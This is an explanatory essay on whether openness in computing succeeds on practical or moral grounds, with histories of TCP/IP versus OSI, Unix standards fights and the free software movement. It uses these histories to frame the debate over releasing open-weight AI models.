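# Does openness succeed on its practical merits, and can moral ideals justify open releases of powerful AI models?

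## What is being opened, and two kinds of reason for opening it

Openness in computing means letting outsiders inspect, use, change or pass on a technology. It was mostly the default in the first decades of digital computers. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, describes how manufacturers often shipped source code, the text programmers write, with their machines because customers did much of the programming themselves. Sharing became a cause in 1983, when the programmer Richard Stallman began campaigning for free software, which users may run, study, change and share. In 1998 part of that community began promoting nearly the same software as "open source", mainly for its practical advantages. The argument has since moved to artificial intelligence. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, whereas a closed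 model can be used only through its developer's product or interface.

People who build and sell technology tend to say that open technologies succeeded because they work with other systems, survive failures and speed up invention, and that moral ideals had little to do with it. Others hold that makers owe openness to users and to society whether or not it performs better.

In *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, Mozilla.ai, an AI company in the Mozilla family, argues for openness on practical grounds. It grants that the ideals are "real and important" but denies that they explain why so much of the world's computing came to rely on Linux (an operating system), PostgreSQL (a database) and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines). It attributes their success to the principle that organisations should not give up ownership of the layers that determine how their systems behave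 and whether they can move them elsewhere. Mozilla.ai sees no harm in renting servers from Amazon or payment processing from Stripe, but it objects to renting a layer whose owner could force every customer into an emergency migration by repricing it, redirecting it or selling the company. In AI, it identifies that layer as the "control plane", the software that decides which model answers which request, and regards the models themselves as short-lived. Mozilla.ai is building such a control plane, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

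Matt Asay, a columnist at InfoWorld, also rejects moral superiority as the explanation for open source's success, but he proposes a different mechanism. Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?* reproduces the core of his column, in which he argues that open source dominates when a technology becomes infrastructure that everyone needs and no one wants to compete on. No company gained an edge from having a better server operating system than its competitors, so Google, Facebook and Amazon shared the upkeep of Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services.

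The two explanations can conflict. Mozilla.ai describes buyers' fears, which are greatest where a layer matters most, whereas Asay describes what producers will give away, which they do most freely when a layer no longer matters to competition. Frontier AI models in 2026 are critical to their users, and their developers compete fiercely. If a business cannot easily replace a model, Mozilla.ai's reasoning gives it a strong reason to want that model open, while Asay's gives the developer a strong reason to keep it closed.

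The publisher Tim O'Reilly offers another explanation, based on architecture more than licences. Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs, grew as a collaborative project even though AT&T kept it under a proprietary licence. OpenOffice had an open licence but a monolithic design, and it never built much of a community. O'Reilly attributes the difference to Unix's small core with standard interfaces, which outsiders could extend without asking permission. All of these accounts rest on a handful of famous cases, most of them successes, which are weak evidence for a general law.

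### Five things that can be open

Much of the confusion comes from calling a whole system "open". *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components, from computing hardware to human labour, each of which can be more or less open. Five objects matter for the longer history of the dispute.

A **standard** is a published set of rules by which separately made systems exchange data. One example is HTTP, which governs how browsers request pages from web servers. A standard is separate from the software that follows it, so a company can sell closed software that follows an open standard. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who led IBM's Internet Division in the 1990s, attributes a major part of the internet's explosive growth to the wide availability of open source implementations of its open standards. This explanation involves both open standards and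 open source software, so separating their effects takes some care.

**Source code** is what free software and open source advocates fought over. Linux is the usual example. By default, copyright lets only the author copy or modify code, so opening it takes a licence as well as publication. The Linux licence grants everyone the right to use, change and redistribute the code.

**Model weights** are what Meta released with its Llama models. Outsiders could download and adapt them without receiving everything that went into making them.

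**Training data** is released much less often. Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, comes with its full training dataset and snapshots saved during training. Researchers inserted new information into the data and watched the model memorise or forget it. The Open Source Initiative says in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that this experiment was possible only because of the fuller release. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplies the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and training code together.

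**Decision-making** is the power to choose what goes into the next version. At the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees the Apache web server and many other projects, a board manages money and intellectual property, while each project's own committee makes the technical decisions. By contrast, Google published Android's code, which attracted app developers and therefore customers, but Nobel and colleagues argue that this did not make it easier to innovate on the operating system itself. They say the result was more lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because switching costs too much.

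The practical case promises three results from opening some or all of these objects, and the results do not always arrive together.

**Interoperability** is the ability of separately made systems to work together through shared interfaces, and it depends mainly on the standard they use. O'Reilly's current example is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI applications connect to outside tools and data. Ten applications and twenty tools could need up to 200 separate connections without a shared protocol, but with one, each of the thirty programs only has to support the protocol once. This benefit is the same whether the underlying model is open or closed.

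**Resilience** is the ability of a system, or of the society using it, to keep working through failure, attack or the loss of a supplier. Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, says that open development produces more resilient software. Whether this is true can depend on whether we consider one organisation or many. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, but if thousands of hospitals run copies of the same model, a single flaw affects them all. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn of such correlated failures when many applications are built on a few base models.

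**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology among users, firms and countries, and it has many causes. Kelkar notes that AT&T licensed Unix to university laboratories for between $150 and $800, with no royalties. The low price and an elegant design that suited teaching explain much of Unix's spread there, even though its license terms were not open in the later sense.

### How weights differ from source code

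A programmer can learn how a program checks passwords by reading the lines of code that do it, but model weights can't be read this way. They are numbers, often many billions, which training adjusts gradually until the model's outputs fit the training examples. No single number corresponds to an instruction such as "refuse this request". Someone who has the weights can run the model, measure its internal activity and test it on any input. As the Open Source Initiative points out, this gives some insight, but without the training code and data (or information about the data), an outsider cannot fully establish why the model produced a given answer.

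Changing a model is also different from editing code. A user fine-tunes it by training it further on new examples, which changes its weights, and can do so without understanding how the original behaviour arose. O'Reilly relays the developer Drew Breunig's observation that each new version of the frontier models moves more of the product's behaviour out of layers that users can edit and into the weights. If that continues, outsiders will learn less and less from access to the surrounding code.

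Open software and open AI models also differ in cost. One person with an ordinary computer can start a useful program, and volunteers who dislike a software project's direction can copy the code and continue it themselves. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes frontier development as stacking many small and medium gains over time, which it calls "extremely expensive". Volunteers with a frontier model's weights can adapt that model, but most could not pay to train its successor, so they depend on some well-funded organisation choosing to release again. Tse and colleagues note that even running and fine-tuning the largest models requires substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits both who benefits and who can readily do harm.

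A developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall it afterwards. The company that hosts a closed model can change it for every user at once, watch for abuse and cut off accounts. Tse and colleagues explain that after an open release, a fix works only where downstream users choose to install it, and the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it and share the altered copy.

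Published source code can't be recalled either, and old versions with known holes stay in use for years, so the contrast with models is partly one of degree. The incentives differ more sharply. Software users have a reason to install security patches, because skipping one leaves their own systems exposed, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues point to one legislative response, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed monitoring and other post-release duties that developers of open-weight frontier models could not fulfil. Nobel and colleagues write that nobody ever proposed anything comparable for open source software, where restrictions had targeted narrow functions such as strong encryption.

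### Practical and principled reasons

A practical reason for openness is that it produces good results, so the reason no longer applies if those results don't appear. A principled reason is based on freedom, fairness or a duty to share, and it holds even where the results are no better. We can tell which kind of reason someone has by asking whether they would still favour opening if the closed version worked better.

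The question comes from the free software movement. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman imagines a powerful, reliable proprietary program. A pure open source enthusiast is surprised and asks for a copy, while a free software activist turns it down and supports a project to write a free replacement.

Hill's *When Free Software Isn't (Practically) Superior* cites studies of SourceForge, a site that hosted free software projects, where the median project had one contributor and a project at the ninety-fifth percentile had five. Most free software therefore never received the distributed peer review that advocates say makes it better. Someone who supports openness because it yields better programs has no reason to prefer those projects to proprietary rivals. Hill still considers each one an achievement because it respects its users' freedom from the first day.

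"Worked better" has to cover more than quality. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, accepts that closed models lead on difficult tasks, by around four months on the estimate he cites, but expects open ones to prevail because they are good enough and cheaper. His argument is entirely practical, even though it favours the weaker product. Mozilla.ai's worry that suppliers may change owners or raise prices is also practical, but concerns the longer term. To apply the test fairly, we should suppose that the closed product is ahead on quality, price and dependability over the years, and then ask whether there is still any reason to open it.

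Asay's account gives no reason to object to renting AI from a cheap, competent landlord. Mozilla.ai's probably doesn't either, since the company is comfortable renting from Amazon. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* uses the same image of tenant and landlord, and part of its complaint is practical, since a landlord can change the terms. But it also objects to people's ability to reason, create and decide passing through systems they do not control and cannot inspect, and that objection would remain even if the landlord were cheap and competent.

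Many advocates give both kinds of reason, so the test is better at classifying arguments than people. The Open Source Initiative defends four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share) and also cites the economic value of open source. It reports with approval that scores of businesses have backed open weights on grounds of access and competition, the kind of practical reasons given in the open letter of July 2026. Nobel and colleagues call openness an "instrumental value", and democratic control is one of the goals they want it to serve. That goal can supply either kind of reason. The reason is practical if openness is only a means that might fail to deliver control, and principled if people have a right to inspect and change the systems that govern them.

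A principled reason for openness can hold even if openness works poorly in practice, but other objections can still outweigh it. For example, someone who believes in a duty to share may also believe in a stronger duty not to endanger others.

### Cause, motive and justification

The debate mixes three questions: what caused open technologies to spread, what motivated the people who made them, and what would justify releasing a particular technology now. We can answer the first from history, and testimony and surveys give evidence about the second. The third requires judging the benefits, harms and duties in the case at hand.

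Mozilla.ai states that ideals are not the main reason for open source's success, but its evidence concerns why organisations adopted the software. That doesn't explain why the software existed in the first place. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, gives a rival account in Fortune (2026). Stallman won Siegel over after about two years of on-and-off debate, went on to turn the same conviction into a movement, and wrote GCC, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Thousands of others contributed. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* likewise credits the success of Linux to the free software movement and its licence. If they are right, companies that chose Linux to save on upkeep were choosing something that other people's moral convictions had helped to produce. Kelkar's history and the Unix case show that programmers shared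 code before the movement existed, so ideals were not necessary for sharing as such, though they may still have been necessary for the particular software and licences that came to dominate.

Evidence about motive is just as mixed. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, 48.7 per cent of responding contributors had an employer who paid them for open source work. Stallman cites an earlier survey, by Lakhani and Wolf, in which a considerable fraction of developers were motivated by the view that software should be free. Both findings can hold, because a paid programmer can also believe that software should be free. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of Llama as a calculated move to make its design an industry standard, undercut rivals that charge for access and attract researchers. Chatham House reports that critics also doubt whether AI companies' retreats from openness had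 as much to do with safety as with protecting their market value. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the discussion.

A developer's motive doesn't settle whether a release is right, since a model published to hurt a competitor may do a great deal of good and one published out of a sincere belief in sharing may help criminals. Motive is better evidence of how long the developer will stay open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, championed open models in 2024, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

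The spread of Linux is evidence about code that people can read, repair and continue on their own, and it applies to model weights only so far as weights share those properties. Wide adoption counts in favour of a release only once we know what is spreading and to whom. Olmo may never have many users, but what researchers learn from it could still be a good justification for releasing it. Justifying the release of a powerful model on practical grounds requires weighing the expected gains from opening particular components against the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Justifying it on principle requires explaining to whom the developer owes the weights, and whether that duty still holds when strangers would bear the harm.

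## How TCP/IP beat a rival open standard (1973 to 1995)

The internet is probably the most famous success that people attribute to openness. Its basic rules, the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP), are published standards that anyone may implement. Their main rival in the 1980s, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), was also a set of published standards. Openness alone therefore cannot explain why TCP/IP spread across the world while OSI had nearly stalled by the early 1990s.

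Both projects aimed to let incompatible computer systems exchange data. In the 1970s IBM, Digital Equipment, Univac and Burroughs each sold their own network. *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008), a history of the free software movement, describes these as closed systems that linked one maker's machines. Suppose a company wants to connect twelve incompatible systems to one another. Each system has eleven partners and each translator serves one pair, so the company needs 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 translators. If all twelve follow a shared standard, it needs only twelve implementations, one per system. Adding a thirteenth system would require twelve more translators without the standard, but only one more implementation with it. (The Model Context Protocol offers the same kind of saving in AI.) General Motors, with dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using mostly incompatible equipment, became a leading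 supporter of OSI for this reason.

The arithmetic shows why a shared standard is useful, but any shared standard would give the same saving. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make systems compatible: users can each adopt a standard separately, a committee can negotiate one, everyone can follow a leader, or converters, such as the 66 translators, can connect systems that use different standards. OSI came from committees, while TCP/IP began with a leader, the US Defense Department, and then spread as organisations adopted it one by one.

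### The split between the two camps

Both designs grew out of packet switching, which Paul Baran at the Rand Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory invented independently in the 1960s. The sending computer breaks a message into packets, which can take separate routes, and the receiving computer reassembles them. The telephone system instead reserved a channel for each call. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, which dates from 1969.

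In *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013), the historian Andrew Russell describes what followed. Engineers disagreed about how much the network itself should do. In a "datagram" network, each packet travels on its own, and the network keeps no record of a connection between sender and receiver. In a "virtual circuit" network, the machines set up a connection first, as in a telephone call. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which suited their existing businesses. An international group of researchers led by Vint Cerf agreed on a datagram design and submitted it in 1975 to the standards body for telecommunications, whose engineers rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned from the group and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA. The two had already published the design that became TCP/IP, and now developed it within a small community of ARPA contractors.

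Many of the other researchers regrouped around a 1977 British proposal to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It called for standards for "open working", and its supporters wanted to make it possible to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Charles Bachman, a database expert who chaired the ISO committee, divided networking into seven layers so that separate groups could work on each. The layers ran from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Every proposal had to pass through four stages, and any interested party had the right to take part.

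IBM took part too. John Day, a member of the US delegation, later recalled that IBM's representatives intervened skilfully in the other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees put both into OSI, which made it larger and more complex.

By the mid-1980s OSI had stronger support than TCP/IP. Digital Equipment, Honeywell and IBM had invested heavily in it, as had the European Economic Community and governments in Europe, North America and Asia. In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015) recalls that almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology. TCP/IP depended on the US Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, but even the US Commerce Department favoured OSI.

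### What TCP/IP was designed to do

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, sets out what the designers wanted. Clark was the internet's chief engineer for several years in the 1980s. The overriding goal was to connect networks that already existed, at first the ARPANET and a military packet radio network. Below it came seven more goals, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail (a gateway is a machine that passes packets between networks).
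2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a new computer takes little effort.
7. Its operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark says that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different network. Survival came first and accounting last because the designers were working for the military, and a commercial design would have reversed the two. The goals were practical, and none concerned users' freedom or a duty to share. The network's openness came mostly from the goals about connecting varied networks under separate management.

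To connect so many kinds of network, the designers required little of each one. A network had to have some form of addressing and carry packets of reasonable size, perhaps at least 100 bytes, with reasonable but not perfect reliability. It did not have to deliver packets in order or guarantee that they arrived. Software in the computers at each end handled both tasks, so engineers had to write it only once for each type of computer, not again for every network. By 1988 the same protocols ran over telephone lines, Ethernet, satellites and amateur radio.

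The design also relied on the end computers to survive failures. When two computers communicate, some machine has to record how many packets one side has sent, how many the other has acknowledged, and how many more the sender may transmit. Some networks kept this record in the switching machines along the route. If a switch failed, the record was lost unless other switches held copies. Those copies were difficult to keep consistent, and enough failures could still destroy them all.

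TCP keeps the record of a connection in the two computers it links. Suppose one is sending the other a file in ten packets, and a gateway fails after the first four have arrived. The receiver has recorded those four. The sender has had no acknowledgement of the fifth, so it sends that packet again, and the transfer continues once the network finds another route. Nobody has to restart the transfer, because the gateway held no information that the connection needed. Clark calls this "fate-sharing". The record is lost only if the computer using it fails, which would end the connection anyway.

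Clark originally wrote that the architecture would completely hide temporary failures, but in comments added in 2013 he called that unrealistic. An application may stall until the failure ends, and TCP then lets it resume if a physical path still exists. The design also places more trust in the end computers, because faulty TCP software on a machine stops its applications from communicating. Clark also noticed in 2013 that he had left security off his list of goals. The paper discussed equipment failures but did not mention that someone might cause them deliberately.

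Clark also conceded that a single network, designed as one system across all its transmission media, might have survived failures better. The designers had rejected that option because they wanted to use existing networks. Because the internet requires so little of its member networks, it cannot rely on them to report their own failures. It has to detect failures itself, which can be slower and less precise. Interoperability and resilience conflicted here, and the designers had ranked interconnection above survival, which came first on their list of secondary goals.

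Generality also reduced efficiency somewhat. A typical packet carried 40 bytes of addressing and control information. That added only four per cent to a packet carrying 1,000 bytes of a file, but when someone typed a single character to a distant computer, the network carried 40 extra bytes to deliver one byte of content.

### What was running by 1990

The Defense Department and the National Bureau of Standards had adopted incompatible protocols for moving data between computers, and they asked for an independent comparison. The resulting National Research Council report, *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985), compared TCP with its OSI counterpart, TP-4. The committee, with members from universities and from companies including IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell, judged the two functionally equivalent and neither intrinsically superior. This is not surprising,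 since TP-4 derived partly from TCP. The committee was also confident that TP-4 would meet military requirements, which included working after many nodes and links had been destroyed. Superior resilience is therefore a poor explanation for why TCP/IP won, at least at this layer.

The council recommended that the department move gradually to OSI, and the department officially accepted the advice. In 1988 the Commerce Department required OSI in computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990.

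The committee was comparing specifications, however, and people could already use TCP/IP. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, most importantly the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. On 1 January 1983 ARPA withdrew support for the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Manufacturers could adapt the Berkeley source code and test the result with machines already on the network. OSI had few implementations to copy and few networks to test against.

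In a late-1980s textbook quoted by Kelty, Carl Sunshine, a member of the council's committee, found it ironic that everyone had come to see OSI as inevitable just as TCP/IP was becoming the standard people actually used. He thought vendors had been too slow to deliver OSI products. Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI and ran networks for physicists, gave a talk in 1989 called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. *Quantifying OSI* (Carpenter, 2026) rejects the suggestion that OSI was never more than marketing. It appealed strongly to people who had to run several incompatible networks, and by the mid-1980s it seemed ready to become a product. But it was not fit for use in 1989, when experiments at a new particle collider needed it, and TCP/IP took its place. In the same exchange, the internet engineer Dave Crocker recalled that a company he worked for, which sold TCP/IP software,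 got much of its revenue from Europe and had ISO's own information technology team as one of its larger customers.

Official policy took years to catch up. In *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, a paper on the federal OSI requirement, Cerf and Mills (1990) called an immediate and complete switch to OSI unrealistic. They argued that TCP/IP already had many users, commercial OSI products were scarce, and the OSI standards for routing, network management and directories were unfinished. Cerf (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, cites that paper and describes wording crafted to let TCP/IP continue indefinitely while OSI matured. Datapro, in its trade guide *GOSIP* (1991), still expected the OSI profile to serve federal users into the next decade as TCP/IP had in the 1980s.

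Two federal bodies had ordered people to change protocols, but only ARPA's order worked. ARPA could disconnect anyone who refused, and its contractors had working software to install. The Commerce Department was telling agencies to buy scarce products.

The World Wide Web then gave people another reason to choose TCP/IP. Tim Berners-Lee built it to run on existing TCP/IP networks and announced it publicly in 1991, and CERN, the physics laboratory where he worked, soon put it in the public domain. Kelty thinks the web persuaded companies to support TCP/IP when they might otherwise not have. But OSI was already in trouble by then. Landweber considers the contest over by 1990, and Kelty writes that TCP/IP had almost completely eclipsed OSI by 1993.

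### Which process was more open?

Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum that openness was OSI's fatal flaw. Any interested party could join the design process, so OSI attracted companies with conflicting plans and some that gained from delay. Hundreds of engineers attended its meetings, where even the choice between "will comply" and "should comply" could lead to complaints. Bachman had foreseen this difficulty in 1978, when he asked an audience to imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing on anything. Cerf and Kahn had ample US government money and were largely sheltered from such politics.

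Russell's first article on OSI, in 2006, presented it as what internet engineers had wanted to avoid. OSI veterans then contacted him, and Day told him he had missed the full story. He came to a more balanced account after further interviews and archival research.

Russell develops the argument in his 2014 book, *Open Standards and the Digital Age*. Andrew Sullivan summarised it on an internet history mailing list, writing that OSI's governance was in an important sense more open than the work that led to TCP/IP. OSI had to satisfy many parties in many countries through voting and negotiation, while the internet's designers had a single customer, the US Defense Department, and could move faster.

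Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, replies to that summary. He accepts that one funder provided the money and sometimes stepped in at important moments, but says that day-to-day decisions required agreement among very independent people. They worked by "rough consensus", meaning strongly dominant agreement, so a few objectors could not stop progress, whereas OSI sought unanimity. He says OSI included everything on anyone's wish list, while the internet included only what was on everyone's. Internet engineers also worked by email between meetings, built prototypes as they wrote specifications and wanted something running quickly.

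Crocker also disputes that OSI was more open. Anyone could read the internet's specifications at every stage, and participation was completely open from about 1987. OSI charged for its documents and tightly restricted who could take part. Kelty agrees that OSI's participants represented governments and companies, while people could join the internet's standards meetings as individuals.

Russell and Crocker are partly talking about different kinds of openness. OSI's decision-making was open in that organisations affected by a standard had a formal say in it, though mainly those that could afford years of meetings. A fairly small group designed TCP/IP, but the text of its standards and its code were more open than OSI's, so a much larger group could read, copy and build on them. The timing supports Russell on one point, because ARPA's contractors had settled the core protocols, and the Defense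 Department had made them mandatory, years before participation became completely open.

For buyers, this difference showed up in the price. A company making OSI equipment had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, while TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it". It was free because American taxpayers had paid for it over many years. Kelty notes that the contest resembles the old dispute between planning and spontaneous order, with spontaneous order winning, but that reading leaves out much of what ARPA did. Landweber blames government interference for the billions that other countries wasted on OSI, but he also lists steady US government support among the reasons for the internet's success.

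### How a larger network can beat a better one

Noel Chiappa, an engineer who had watched the contest, thought Russell described it accurately but paid too much attention to committees. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) argues that ordinary users did not care how the standards were written. They wanted to communicate, and more people were already on the internet. Each new user made the internet more attractive to the next.

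Each user of a technology gains when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models this effect formally. A customer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that customer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of belonging to a network of *y* users. The extra value grows with the network, but each additional user adds less than the one before. The customer buys the brand whose total value exceeds its price by the most. Customers have to choose before they know how large each network will become, so they rely on their expectations, and the model considers only outcomes in which those expectations prove correct.

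In the model, when products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead either to several firms surviving or to one firm taking the whole market. If customers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate. When all the products work together, the only outcome is that the firms share the market equally.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a lower-quality standard can win. Suppose the value of a standard to each user is its quality plus 0.01 for every user it has. Standard A has a quality of 6 and 1,000 users, so its value is 6 + 10 = 16. Standard B has a quality of 10 and 100 users, so its value is 10 + 1 = 11. A newcomer will join A, which increases A's lead.

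All 1,100 people would be better off together on B, where each would get 10 + 11 = 21, than together on A, where each would get 17. But someone who switches from A to B on their own goes from 16 to about 11. B catches up only when it has 350 users and A has 750, when both are worth 13.5. About 250 people would have to move first and accept a loss until others followed.

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) calls this problem "excess inertia". When a change has to be gradual, the first to move bear too much of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. People may instead rush to a new standard and strand the users of the old one, which the paper calls "excess momentum".

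With a good translator between A and B, every user could reach all 1,100 people, so A would be worth 17 and B 21, and newcomers would choose on quality. A's users would gain slightly, but the company selling A would lose its lead. This is why Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. The politics of OSI fit this pattern fairly well. Its early supporters wanted to open up markets that IBM and the telephone monopolies dominated, and IBM steered the work to suit its own business.

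The theory fits the outcome less well. If expectations decided such contests, OSI should have won, because governments, manufacturers and textbook writers expected it to for most of the 1980s. In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers can buy any product they expect to succeed, but OSI products were often not ready to buy, and TCP/IP gained users while customers waited. In the example, the losing standard is also clearly better, whereas the National Research Council found no such gap between TCP and TP-4. With quality about equal, even a modest lead in users could be enough for TCP/IP to win.

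Some economists doubt that network effects cause as much harm as these models suggest. Margolis and Stan Liebowitz argue that ownership and contracts can often solve the problem, since an owner who gains from a larger network has a reason to pay people to join it. Nobody owned TCP/IP in that sense, but ARPA did much of what an owner would do. It paid for early implementations, and in 1983 it moved everyone on the ARPANET to the new protocol at once, so no one had to switch first.

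Users of an open standard can find it very hard to leave, even though no owner can raise the price. Network effects soon made TCP/IP hard to change. By 1992 its designers knew it had routing and addressing problems they had not foreseen, and several leaders of the internet's standards bodies suggested considering an OSI protocol as a replacement for IP. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders. The community defined its own successor, IP version 6, in 1996, but it carried only about one per cent of internet traffic in 2013.

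### Unix and the fight over the word "open"

Computer makers were fighting over another open standard in the same years. Customers in the 1980s wanted "open systems", which they could assemble from several makers' products without depending on one supplier. Unix seemed the obvious choice of operating system because it ran on many kinds of hardware. But AT&T had licensed it to many manufacturers, and each had changed its version to stand out. By the mid-1980s, Kelty reports, more than 100 versions were in use, and a program written for one might not run on another.

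The obvious remedy was a standard interface, a list of functions that every version of Unix would offer to programs. A user group published one in 1984, and the industry ignored it. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, developed another, called POSIX, while AT&T promoted its own. Rivals distrusted AT&T's definition because AT&T would be the first to implement any change. European manufacturers formed a consortium, X/Open, to reconcile the competing definitions.

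In October 1987 AT&T agreed to buy a fifth of Sun Microsystems, a fast-growing maker of Unix workstations, and the two planned to merge their versions of Unix. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others responded in 1988 by founding the Open Software Foundation to create a competing standard. AT&T, Sun and seventeen other manufacturers then founded Unix International to defend theirs, and about ten companies belonged to both groups.

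The suppliers all said they favoured openness. Sun's advertisements promised customers that they were no longer locked into the company that made their computers, "Even if it's us." One speaker quoted in a book of the period said that to any supplier, open meant "our products" and proprietary meant "everyone else's products". The marketing consultant Regis McKenna said a company should support new standards early so that it could help control them and take credit for them, but should keep something proprietary, because otherwise computers would become commodities and nobody would make money.

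No Unix consortium won. Microsoft took a huge share of the market with its proprietary Windows, and AT&T sold its Unix business in 1993. Kelty attributes the failure to intellectual property. Unix makers could publish their interfaces while keeping their source code secret, and the interface definitions were too open to interpretation to make the versions truly compatible. Microsoft could settle questions of interpretation inside one company. TCP/IP avoided the problem because the Berkeley code gave everyone the same working example to copy and test against.

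Kelty also finds a moral side to the demand for open systems. Many customers thought they had a right to control the systems they bought and saw proprietary suppliers as close to criminal monopolists. But their idea of openness was a market in which anyone with money could buy compatible parts, with no right to copy or change the software. Stallman later compared this kind of openness to choosing which company's chain to wear on each leg and said, "What I want is not to be chained by anyone." Users got shared source code in the 1990s with Linux, after the Unix companies had refused to share theirs with one another.

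## From free software to open source (1983 to 2011)

Richard Stallman announced the GNU Project in 1983 for moral reasons, and it produced much of a free operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux in 1991, and Linux supplied the last missing piece.

In *The GNU Project*, Stallman traces his cause to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where he started work in 1971. The programmers there wrote their own operating system and let other universities and companies use their programs. In 1981 a spin-off company hired nearly all of them, and the laboratory soon switched to a manufacturer's closed system. Programmers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement even to get a runnable copy of an operating system for the newer computers of the time. Stallman had already seen how such agreements affected other people when someone refused to give him the source code of the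 program that controlled the laboratory's printer, which left him unable to add the features it lacked.

Richard Stallman decided to write an operating system that people could share. He made it compatible with Unix so that Unix users could switch easily, and named it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". In January 1984 he resigned from MIT so that the university could not claim the work and impose terms on it.

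### The four freedoms

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user of a free program must have:

- **Freedom 0:** to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- **Freedom 1:** to study how it works and change it.
- **Freedom 2:** to redistribute copies, so that they can help others.
- **Freedom 3:** to distribute their own modified versions.

The numbering starts at 0 because the project had only three freedoms around 1990 and later decided that the freedom to run a program was more basic than the others. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. The definition doesn't concern price, and anyone may sell copies. A licence fails the definition if it forbids commercial use. It also fails if it forbids uses the developer dislikes, and this rule causes difficulty when people apply it to powerful AI models. The freedoms must also be permanent, so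 a developer cannot withdraw them from a user who has done nothing wrong.

Stallman argues that if users cannot change a program, its developer has power over them, deciding what it does to them as well as for them. The GNU Project calls such a program "an instrument of unjust power". Few users can program, but users can control a program collectively by using changes that others have made. Stallman also regards helping others as the basis of society, and someone who accepts a closed program usually has to promise not to share it with a neighbour. He calls nonfree software a social problem because even a closed program that works perfectly can stop its users from helping one another.

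One could object that a customer who willingly accepts a closed program is not wronged. Stallman would answer that the agreement also affects the customer's neighbour, who never agreed to it. A defender of closed software can reply that the neighbour had no claim on the program. Much then depends on whether developers have a natural right to own software. Stallman denies that they do, and points out that American legal tradition treats copyright as an artificial monopoly that the government grants.

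He also challenges the assumption that nobody would write useful software without power over its users. That is a factual claim, and GNU was partly an attempt to refute it. But he did not want the moral case to depend on whether the attempt succeeded. He writes that GNU would have a social and an ethical advantage over Unix even without a technical one.

### How copyleft works

An author can free a program by giving up the copyright, but then anyone can make a closed version. MIT released the X Window System under a permissive licence, which also allows closed versions. Computer companies added X to their Unix systems without providing the source code and under nondisclosure agreements, so most users had a proprietary copy even though MIT's version was free. Stallman says the developers did not mind, because they wanted many users and did not care whether those users had freedom.

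He did care, and his remedy was "copyleft", which uses copyright law to keep a program free. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains the method, which works as follows:

1. The author claims copyright in the program, so nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without permission.
2. The author then gives everyone permission to do all of these things.
3. The permission has a condition. Anyone who distributes the program, or a program derived from it, must do so on the same terms and make the source code available.
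4. Someone who distributes a closed version has broken the condition and no longer has permission, so they are infringing the author's copyright.

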